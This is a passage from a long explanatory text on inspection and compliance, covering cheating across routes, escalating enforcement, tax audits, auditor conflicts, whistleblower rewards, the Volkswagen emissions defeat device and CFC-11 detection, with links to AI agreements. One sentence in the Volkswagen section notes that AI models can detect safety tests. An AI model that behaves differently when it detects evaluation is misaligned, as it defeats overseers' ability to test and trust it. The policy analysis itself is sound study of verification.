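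The rule also doesn't account for violations that a party spreads over several routes. Baker and colleagues say that spreading a violation could make detection either more or less likely, depending on the probabilities involved and how they are correlated. Suppose an agreement bans unreported projects larger than 10,000 chips, and inspectors look for violations of that size on each route. A party could run 6,000 chips at a hidden site and another 6,000 off the books in a declared data center, exceeding the limit in total but not on either route. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as checking each of two routes for violations half as large as the overall limit. But smaller violations are harder to tell from statistical noise, so the margin could lead to more false alarms or more expensive inspections.

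### Which violations accumulate risk

Small chances of detection add up most for violations that need many sites, many people or a long time. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87%, while for a team of ten it is under 10%. The real figure for the large project may be lower, because colleagues who share loyalties or fears do not act independently. A hidden data center that runs for two years gives satellite analysts, informants and inspectors many chances to notice it.

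A violator may benefit early in a long violation, and only checks made before then can prevent that. If one year of cheating were enough for the chemical plant to benefit, inspectors would have only a 22% chance of stopping it in time.

Quick violations by a few people accumulate very little risk of detection. An employee who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or a small team that falsifies a single safety test may have to get past only one or two checks. More frequent inspections do little about such cases unless the act leaves a lasting record that the violator can't erase.

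## Choosing whom to inspect and when

Random sampling gives every site the same chance of a visit, but most inspectors have some idea of who is likely to cheat and can inspect those parties more often. They can also watch a party more closely after catching it, so a violation can have worse consequences even if the fine stays the same.

### The Harrington paradox

*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) quotes three observations that the economist Winston Harrington made in 1988 about pollution control in the United States. Inspectors seldom visited most polluters, and most states rarely imposed fines even when they found violations, yet people thought that polluters complied "a large part of the time". If both the chance of a penalty and its size are small, few firms should find it worth paying for clean equipment. Economists came to call this mismatch the Harrington paradox.

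Harrington's own explanation was that an agency can sort firms by their record. As Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe his model, inspectors rarely visit firms they regard as cooperative and enforce the rules much more heavily against the others. When the agency finds a violation, it moves the firm into the closely watched group, and the firm can leave only after inspectors find it in compliance. A firm that is caught therefore faces closer scrutiny as well as any fine.

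Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 identical plants, each of which saves $100,000 a year by violating. The law caps the fine at $200,000. The agency can carry out 240 inspections a year, and an inspection always reveals a current violation. If the agency spreads its inspections evenly, a violating plant has a 24% chance of being fined each year. Even at the maximum fine, it would pay an average of $48,000 a year, less than the $100,000 it saves, so every plant violates.

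Now the agency splits the plants into two groups:

- In the rarely inspected group, it visits 20% of plants a year. It doesn't fine the violators it finds but moves them to the closely watched group.
- In the closely watched group, it visits 30% of plants a year. It fines violators $200,000 and sends complying plants back to the rarely inspected group.

A plant that keeps violating in the closely watched group stays there forever and pays an average of $60,000 a year in fines. If it complies, it spends $100,000 a year for a little over three years on average. It then returns to the rarely inspected group, where it can violate for about five years before the agency catches it again. This cycle costs the plant an average of $40,000 a year, its cheapest option (ignoring interest).

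In the long run, 400 plants are in the closely watched group and comply, while 600 are in the other group and violate. The agency makes 120 visits to each group, so it needs no more inspections than before. Compliance rises from zero to 40%, and no plant pays a fine, because the agency finds violations only in the group it doesn't fine.

These plants still comply only while the agency is watching them closely. But if close scrutiny itself costs a plant more than $150,000 a year on top of the cost of compliance, for example by taking up managers' time and driving away customers, the plant does best to comply in both groups. The closely watched group then stays empty, and 200 inspections a year are enough for full compliance.

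People's compliance may change less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. It did in a laboratory game based on the model, which Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. They attribute the difference to participants' limited ability to work out their best strategy.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest another possible explanation for the paradox, which is that an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. For instance, it might overlook a problem at one of a company's plants if the company keeps another plant clean.

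### How large was the paradox?

Nyborg and Telle doubt that anyone had established the paradox. Harrington's paper was mainly theoretical, and its evidence came from US studies of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Several later papers relied on that paper or its sources, but one of the main sources contains evidence of widespread violations. Two other studies of lenient enforcement found violation rates that were often far above 50%. Compliance is also paradoxical only if it costs more than the expected penalty, and researchers seldom have good data on its cost.

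Norway seemed at first to show the same pattern. The pollution authority inspected firms that had to report their emissions every 27 months on average, ranging from every 15 months for the potentially most harmful firms to every 70 months for the least. It usually responded to a violation with a warning letter, and it rarely found serious, persistent violations.

But Nyborg and Telle found that minor violations, which the authority treated leniently, were common. Serious violations were rare, and firms faced a credible threat of harsh punishment for them, with up to 15 years in prison allowed by law. Inspectors could also spend several days at a firm, and they mostly checked equipment and internal routines, which are hard to fake for a visit. Neglect of these was probably much more likely to be detected than the inspection rate alone would imply. In the published version, *Firms' Compliance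 to Environmental Regulation* (2006), they slightly softened their conclusion, from saying that the paradox "dissolves" to saying that the pattern "seems less paradoxical".

Their evidence casts more doubt on the puzzle than on Harrington's solution. The Norwegian inspectors did return sooner to firms that worried them, and an agency can gain from doing this whether or not compliance is surprisingly high.

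### Escalating enforcement in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar system for air pollution. A plant with an unresolved violation becomes a "regular violator", and one with especially serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator". A high priority violator can leave that status only after resolving all its outstanding violations.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this escalation achieves. They used records from 2007 to 2013 on about 108,000 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors:

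| Status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

Plants were officially in compliance in 95.6% of quarters, though that figure leaves out undetected violations. The fines rise partly because high priority violators commit worse violations, so the table alone doesn't show how much the EPA escalates.

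Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that went through the whole process. In 2011 a valve that should have been open was closed, and the resulting leak put the refinery on the high priority list. When it had another minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine because the refinery was on the list. It left the list in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

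To estimate the costs to plants, the economists fitted a model of when a plant invests in cleaner equipment. In a version where all plants have the same costs, an investment is as costly as a $480,000 fine, and each quarter of high priority status is as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of the actual fines and inspections that come with it. If we add the average fine, a plant loses about $19,000 for each quarter it stays on the list. Over six years, these losses add up to about the cost of the investment.

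They then simulated a system in which all violators pay the same fines, regardless of their record. If total fines stayed the same as before, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

These results depend heavily on how much compliance costs differ between plants. A flat fine may be enough to make a plant with low costs fix its problem, while a plant with higher costs stays in violation indefinitely. Escalating fines let regulators be lenient with the first plant and still put pressure on the second. In a 2019 draft of the paper, flat fines raised the damage by 167% when plants' costs differed, but only about 21% when all plants had the same costs.

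The simulation also leaves inspections unchanged, so its results concern escalating fines and the burden of high priority status, not closer inspection. Escalating fines further would have achieved little, since doubling them for high priority violators reduced the damage by less than 3% in the draft's simulations.

Some regulators extend this approach from plants to their owners. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studies rules in Texas under which a violation at one plant can bring tougher enforcement at others with the same owner. A company with 20 plants therefore has more to lose from a violation at any one of them.

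### More inspections or better-chosen ones

An agency that chooses whom to inspect could choose badly or spare its friends. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) tested what happens when inspectors lose some of this discretion. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had been inspecting the plants in the study just over once a year on average.

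J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 480 plants to receive extra inspections and 480 to carry on as before. Each plant in the first group got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections. The regulator couldn't choose which plants in the first group got the extra visits, and the officials who decided on punishments didn't know which group a plant was in.

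Extra inspections raised the share of pollution readings within the legal limits by only about 2.5 percentage points, from about 60% at plants without them, according to a final survey reported in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). That effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

The researchers attribute this to the random visits finding fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, an inspection the regulator assigned reduced pollution by three times as much as a random one. The regulator achieved this with information about pollution that Duflo and colleagues consider poor.

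The effect may also have been weak because officials usually took no action after an inspection and seem to have punished mainly the worst violators. Inspecting moderate violators more often would then do little to raise their chance of a penalty.

Agencies still need some random inspections to find out whom to target. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) describes how Norway's tax authority used them. In 2013 it audited 15,000 taxpayers chosen at random from about 310,000 who had claimed large deductions. About 20% of the wage earners it audited had claimed deductions they weren't entitled to. The authority used the results to train a machine learning model that scores each taxpayer's risk from about 50 characteristics, and in 2014 it audited people with scores above a cutoff.

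The random audits also reduced what people claimed afterward, by an average of over 2,000 Norwegian kroner per year in the first two years and somewhat over 1,000 per year in the next two. The extra tax from these later years exceeded what the audits had brought in directly. The effect was larger for people with higher risk scores, which is another reason to target them.

A risk score can only reflect violations that auditors found. If auditors can't recognize a certain kind of evasion, the model will rate people who use it as low risk. IRS examiners' failure to find offshore accounts could have caused this error in a model.

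Targeting also makes some parties safe from inspection, and they may work this out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are in violation, and a risk score places 40 of them among the 200 riskiest plants. An agency with 100 visits would expect to find five violators by choosing plants at random and 20 by inspecting only among the riskiest 200. But the other 800 plants would then face no risk of inspection, and more of them might start to violate. If the agency instead reserves 20 visits for those 800, it expects to find about 16 violators, and each of the 800 faces a 2.5% chance of inspection. Finding four fewer violators is a fairly small loss if penalties are high enough for that chance to deter violations. If penalties are only twice the gain from violating, a 2.5% chance deters nobody, and the agency might as well use those visits elsewhere unless it needs them to keep its risk scores accurate.

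### Pollution on days without monitoring

Inspectors who choose the right party can still miss violations if that party knows when they are coming. The EPA's air monitoring network provides an unusually clear test of this, because many monitors for particle pollution (soot, dust and similar matter) run only every sixth day, and the agency publishes the dates a year in advance. A monitor on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. A county that exceeds the national limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal highway money.

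*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly constant across the five unmonitored days.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without some response to the schedule. Zou also found no such gap around sites with daily monitoring. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap around it disappeared, because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored.

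Responses were much larger than average when a county had something to lose. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below it. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can presumably shift production more easily.

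Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. They issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. This is direct evidence that some officials paid attention to the monitoring schedule, but he estimates that the schedule affected only about 100 warnings, too few to explain much of the gap.

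More frequent monitoring helped a lot. Around sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. Another option is to randomize the dates, which would require no extra measurements. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would be more costly to administer. Random dates might also fail to surprise the right people, because local agencies do much of the monitoring themselves and would have to know the dates to prepare.

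Whoever runs an air pollution monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors stopped working more often on days when local governments expected bad air. A monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

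### Volkswagen and the recognizable test

Zou compares the pollution gap to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company exploited the predictability of a test procedure. Regulators measured car exhaust mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized these conditions from signals such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test but not in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

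An unannounced laboratory test would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the software responded to the test procedure regardless of the date. Testing ten times as many cars in the laboratory would not have helped either. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Regulators face the same difficulty with AI models that detect safety tests.

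### When each kind of inspection works best

Targeted inspections work best when a small share of parties causes most of the harm and inspectors have some idea who they are. The threat of future scrutiny works only if violators expect to remain under the same rules for a long time. It would do little to deter a company about to close, or a government that expects one successful violation to give it a lasting advantage. Inspectors can still target such parties, but they need evidence of what is happening now, because a clean record is weak evidence of whether a party will commit a first violation.

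Random inspections are more useful when inspectors know very little, or when violators can learn what attracts attention and avoid it. In an agreement between rivals, random selection also makes it harder to call a visit harassment, so parties may accept visits they would refuse if the other side chose the targets.

Surprise matters if a party can hide or stop a violation before inspectors arrive. A plant that never bought a filter can't install one overnight, so inspectors lose little by announcing their visit, and the notice helps ensure that the right staff and records are available. A plant that owns a filter but switches it off to save electricity can switch it back on within minutes, so even an hour's notice could ruin the inspection. Nyborg and Telle give a more extreme example, in which someone pours hazardous liquid into a river for five minutes a month and leaves no trace. Even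 a surprise visit would almost certainly miss that, so inspectors would need a sensor in the river or a witness.

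## Self-reports and the records that check them

Inspectors visit a plant a few days a year at most, while its managers, staff, suppliers and customers see it much more often. Regulators can use some of what these people know by requiring the plant to report on itself and checking its report against records that others keep.

Requiring self-reports helps even if the regulator audits very few of them. Suppose a plant must neutralize its acid waste with lime, and its supplier tells the regulator that it sold the plant 20 tons last year. That figure alone shows very little, because the plant may have produced hardly any waste. But if the plant must also declare how much waste it treated, and that amount would take 100 tons of lime, a computer can find the conflict without anyone visiting the site. The plant could declare less waste, but it would then need false production figures to match, and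 its customers' purchase records might contradict those.

A signed statement also makes a violation easier to prove. A manager who kept quiet about a leak can claim he didn't know about it. If he signed a declaration that there was no leak, that excuse is weaker, and he can be punished for the false statement as well as the leak. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) shows that self-reports can improve enforcement for this reason even when some of them are still false.

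A self-report is much less reliable when no other record can contradict it. The best evidence comes from income tax, because people report some income that an employer or bank also reports, and some that nobody else does.

### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven and colleagues compared the two kinds of income in an experiment with the Danish tax authority. Their random sample contained 25,020 employees (including pensioners and unemployed people) and 17,764 self-employed people. The authority chose about half of them at random for an audit of the tax returns they filed in 2007, and gave them no warning. Examiners checked every item on these returns, which took up 21% of the authority's auditing resources that year. The authority left the other half alone for comparison. (It later sent some employees in both halves letters about future audits, which the next section discusses.)

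Danish employers, banks and pension funds send most of their figures to the tax authority by the end of January. In March the authority sends each taxpayer a return with these figures filled in, and taxpayers can change it until the start of May. Anyone who lowers a wage on the form contradicts a figure the authority already has.

The examiners found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties had reported, compared with 37% for self-reported income. The second figure probably exaggerates the problem because it is a share of net income, and self-reported gains and deductions nearly cancel out, which leaves a small total to divide by. If we count only positive amounts, the rates are 0.2% and 15.8%. Self-reported income made up about 5% of all net income but accounted for 87% of detected evasion.

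The self-employed evaded tax far less on income that third parties reported, such as a firm's payments to a contractor. Their evasion rate was 0.9% on that income and 11.6% on self-employment income that nobody else reported. So a greater willingness to cheat among the self-employed, who report most of their own income, doesn't explain why evasion is higher on self-reported income. Withholding, where an employer deducts the tax before paying the wage, doesn't explain it either. When third parties reported income without withholding tax from it, the evasion rate was still only 2.1%.

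Social and economic factors such as gender, church membership and home ownership explained about 2% of the variation in whether examiners corrected a return, while the presence and size of self-reported income explained about 17%.

These figures cover only the evasion that examiners could detect. Examiners have less evidence when nobody else has a record, so the true difference is probably larger. The experiment randomized audits, not third-party reports, so it can't strictly prove that the reports cause people to comply. Kleven and colleagues think it implausible that none of the link is causal, and the results for the self-employed support that view.

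"Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?" concludes that overall tax evasion in Denmark is low mostly because Danes are unable to cheat successfully, not because they are unwilling. Suppose an employee earned 300,000 kroner in wages and 20,000 kroner from private tutoring. The tax authority audits about 4% of taxpayers a year, so she could leave out the tutoring with little risk. If she understated her wages, the authority would almost certainly notice, because her employer reports them too. Even with no scruples, she would hide only the tutoring income, about 6% of her total.

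Honesty probably still plays some part. As far as the examiners could tell, people also declared most of the income that nobody else had reported, and a purely calculating person would have hidden more of it.

### Misreporting in the United States

US data show a similar pattern. The IRS estimates how much income people misreport, depending on who else reports it:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
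|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reporting and withholding, such as wages | 1% |
| Substantial third-party reporting without withholding | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting, such as the income of sole proprietors | 55% |

These are still the latest estimates, and they use audits of returns for 2014 to 2016.

The US rates aren't directly comparable with the Danish ones because the US rates include the IRS's statistical correction for income that auditors missed. This correction is especially large for sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses alone. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, shows that the correction raises the estimate of their unpaid tax from $34 billion to $80 billion a year.

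The rates in both countries include honest mistakes. These are probably more common among sole proprietors, since keeping business accounts is harder than copying a wage from a form. In the audits that GAO analyzed, about 65% of sole proprietors had understated their business income, by an average of $13,500. But 7.5% had overstated it, presumably by mistake, by an average of $3,500. Some of the difference between 1% and 55% may therefore come from mistakes rather than evasion.

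Third-party reports can also shift evasion to items they don't cover. If banks start to report a shop's card sales, the owner may declare those sales and overstate his costs by the same amount. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, cite research from Ecuador suggesting that such offsetting limits what third-party reports can achieve.

### Why large firms find it hard to collude

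Third-party reports would be useless if an employer and its staff agreed to report lower wages and share the tax they saved. The tax system makes this harder by giving the parties opposing interests. A firm that reports lower wages shows a higher profit and has to pay tax on that instead. Value-added tax also creates opposing interests, because a seller wants to understate a sale while the business that buys from it wants to overstate the purchase.

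A firm could still keep two sets of books and show the government the false one. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue that this becomes riskier as the firm grows, because a large firm needs accurate records to operate and many employees see them. Any of those employees might reveal the true figures by mistake, after a quarrel or out of conscience.

In their model, each of N employees does this with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes the firm is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for repeated inspections. If the penalty is a share θ of the evaded tax, evasion stops paying when:

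1 − (1 − ε)^N ≥ 1/(1 + θ)

The right-hand side is the usual threshold for tax evasion. With a penalty of 75% and a 1% chance that any given employee talks, evasion becomes unprofitable once the firm has 85 employees, or 847 if the chance is 0.1%. The model assumes that the government never discovers anything unless an insider talks, so a large firm may have good reason to comply even if nobody audits it at random.

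The result changes if employees know only whether the firm reports their own pay truthfully. The firm can then hide the pay of a few people at the top and report everyone else's correctly. In the example with a 1% chance and a 75% penalty, a firm whose top staff all earn the same would do best to hide the pay of 37 of them. It stops well before 85 because each additional person puts the savings from all the others at risk. Its risk of exposure is then about 31%, which isn't enough to deter it. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite illegal corporate tax shelters as a real case, since only a few accountants may understand them.

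Random audits of Danish firms fit the theory. Examiners detected an evasion rate of 4.7% at firms with no employees and much lower rates at larger ones. But large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, including how closely banks and shareholders examine their accounts.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Governments can make collusion more fragile by paying people to expose it. Suppose a firm with 20 employees evades $1 million in tax and divides the savings equally, so that each employee gains $50,000. The government offers an informant 10% of whatever it recovers. An employee who reports the scheme loses her $50,000 but receives $100,000. (Fines raise both amounts in the same proportion, so they don't affect the comparison.)

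For nobody to be tempted, each employee's share of the savings must be at least as large as the reward, which is a share δ of the total. The employees' shares add up to 1, so N × δ can't be more than 1. A scheme that everyone in the firm knows about can therefore survive only if:

N ≤ 1/δ

In Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's model, paying an informant 10% of the recovered tax breaks up any evasion scheme with more than ten participants. They report that the IRS pays informants 15–30% of the tax it recovers in cases above $2 million. At 15%, the model implies that no group of seven or more could trust each other not to inform.

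The reward can also be so large that it encourages evasion. Suppose the penalty is 75% of the unpaid tax and the informant receives half of everything the government recovers. A firm that owes $1 million could evade the tax and then have an employee report it. The firm would pay $1.75 million and the employee would collect $875,000, so their combined cost would be $875,000 instead of $1 million. To prevent this, the reward share must not exceed θ/(1 + θ), where θ is the penalty rate. The limit is 43% in this case, but only 17% when the penalty is 20%. A program that pays a larger share needs another safeguard, such as refusing to reward people who planned the scheme.

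Frauds involving far more than seven people do occur. The main reason is probably that the basic model leaves out the consequences of informing on an employer, such as losing the job, searching for a new one and falling out with colleagues. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez acknowledge this and conclude that, once these consequences are included, only larger groups are too fragile to cheat.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. In 82% of the cases where an employee who exposed the fraud could be identified, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. US law already banned some kinds of retaliation in those years, so legal protection alone evidently didn't make whistleblowing safe.

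Their data also suggest that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

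Percentage rewards should work best against large violations, because the reward grows with the sum at stake, while what the informant loses depends mostly on her career. In the example with 20 employees, the informant nets $50,000 before fines, which may not make up for a lost job. If the firm had evaded $100 million, she would net $5 million.

### Lower penalties for those who confess

The violator usually knows the most about a violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how an authority can get violators to confess without encouraging more violations.

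Suppose the authority inspects each firm with probability p, always recognizes a violation when it inspects, and imposes a penalty s. A risk-neutral firm violates if its gain exceeds the average penalty, ps. If the authority offers a lower penalty r to any firm that confesses before an inspection, a violator will accept if r is no higher than ps. When r is set equal to ps, or a tiny amount below, violators confess, but a violation still costs them the same on average. The same firms violate as before, and the authority no longer has to inspect those that confess.

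For example, suppose there are 1,000 firms, each inspection costs $20,000, the authority inspects 10% of firms, and the penalty is $1 million. The average penalty is then $100,000, and 300 firms stand to gain more than that by violating:

| | No reduction for confessing | $100,000 penalty for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that violate | 300 | 300 |
| Firms the authority inspects | 100 | 70 |
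| Cost of inspections | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Average total of penalties | $30 million | $30 million |

The size of the reduction matters. If the authority charged only $50,000 for a confession, firms that could gain between $50,000 and $100,000 by violating would start to do so. If it charged $150,000, nobody would confess. When the risk of detection is 2%, the penalty for confessing has to be 98% below the full penalty, which may be hard to defend in public.

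Firms might also confess to something minor to hide something worse. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to keep inspecting firms that confess to minor violations, but less often than those that confess to nothing. Suppose the penalty for confessing is $40,000 for a minor violation and $100,000 for a major one, and a firm that lies pays $1 million in total if the authority finds out. The authority then has to inspect 6.25% of the firms that confess to a minor violation. A major violator that confesses only to a minor violation would pay $40,000 for certain and another $960,000 with a probability of 6.25%, which again averages $100,000.

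Kaplow and Shavell find further advantages to confession when they relax their assumptions. Risk-averse violators will pay somewhat more than the expected fine, ps, to avoid the uncertainty. The authority can threaten liars with prison without imprisoning violators who confess. If inspections sometimes miss violations, the authority needs more inspections to deter violators, so it saves more by not inspecting those who confess. However, processing every confession costs money.

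The commitment problem from inspection games also applies to self-reporting. In the example, all 300 violators confess, so the 70 inspections find only compliant firms. But the authority can't cut the inspections without removing the reason to confess.

### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA has reduced penalties since 1995 for companies that report their own violations. Under the 2000 version of this policy, a company must find the violation through its own systematic audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. The EPA then waives the punitive part of the fine but can still recover whatever the company gained from the violation.

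Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, this gives companies that violate on purpose a reason not to confess. They violate because they gain more than the average penalty, so they would lose by confessing if they had to give up the whole gain. We would therefore expect companies to use the policy mainly to report mistakes and violations that brought in little money.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found by its usual methods, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. This is consistent with companies hiding their serious violations, but they may also find more paperwork errors than illegal discharges when they audit themselves.

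The theory also predicts that companies confess only if they think they might otherwise be caught. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Their later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance, and that regulators examined them less closely. This suggests that regulators saved some effort and weren't badly wrong to trust these facilities.

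But companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have been improving anyway. These comparisons also can't show whether the policy left the total number of violations unchanged, which is the more surprising half of Kaplow and Shavell's result.

### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

Many regulators rely on a private auditor's report as the independent record, even though the regulated firm chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what this does to the reports. (Outside assessors of AI companies can face similar conflicts of interest, which a later section covers.)

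Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its license for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one honestly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

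The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
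- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked some plants under the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below it, presumably because a plant that reports very low pollution might look suspicious.

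Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest report. The researchers' other experiment in Gujarat, which more than doubled inspections, had little effect on compliance. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that better information about the worst polluters was more effective than many extra inspections.

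The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat checks. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year.

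The reform was fairly cheap, but an honest audit still cost almost twice as much as the old kind. It also relied on a regulator willing to take the choice of auditor away from the plants. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants and their new auditors to start colluding.

### CFC-11 and the record in the air

Some violations leave a physical record that no party controls. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no international inspectors and relies on governments to report how much of these chemicals they produce and use. One of the chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries were supposed to stop nearly all production of it by 2010, and they reported that they had.

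Scientists can check this by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere. The gas stays there for about 50 years on average, so natural processes remove roughly 2% of it a year. If the concentration falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. Old foam and refrigerators release the gas for decades, so some emissions were bound to continue, but those emissions should have declined gradually.

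Emissions rose instead. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell only about half as fast after 2012 as it had in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25%. They suspected unreported new production, because old products were unlikely to have started leaking so much faster.

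A global average can't show who is responsible. The same year, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up air from eastern China. They found that emissions in eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

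*A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) estimates that global emissions then fell by 18,000 tons in a single year, to about 52,000 tons, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. China had stepped up inspections of chemical and foam producers after the 2018 findings, which probably explains much of the decline, although the publicity alone may have deterred some producers.

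The measurements revealed the violation because it was large and the gas spreads around the world. Uncertainty about leaks from old products would have hidden the emissions from a small illegal factory. It also took about five years from the start of the increase to its publication, and in that time manufacturers put much of the new CFC-11 into foam. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tons to the stock in existing products by 2020, and most of this will probably leak out over the coming decades.

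## What potential violators believe about the risk

Deterrence depends on the risk that a party believes it faces. If inspectors would detect a factory's violations 30% of the time but its managers think the figure is 3%, the managers will decide as if it were 3%. The deterrence threshold worked out earlier therefore applies to the believed probability. An agency can fail to deter violations even when it catches many violators, and it can deter most violations while catching very few if potential violators overestimate the risk.

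### How beliefs form and drift

Business owners in Uruguay greatly overestimated their risk of a tax audit. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, asked owners of small and medium-sized firms how likely the tax authority was to audit a firm like theirs within three years. Owners who had received no information about audits put the chance at 40.7% on average, but the true figure was about 11.7%. A third of them answered 50%, which may have meant "I don't know", but without those answers the average was still 31.5%. The same owners were almost exactly right about the penalty, estimating it at 30.5% of the unpaid tax.

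One likely reason is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, and audits are memorable. Penalties are also public, whereas audit rates are hard to find. Personal experience seems to matter too. Firms that had gone through an audit in the past three years put their future risk at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the others. (Some of that difference may be justified, since tax authorities often return to firms they distrust.)

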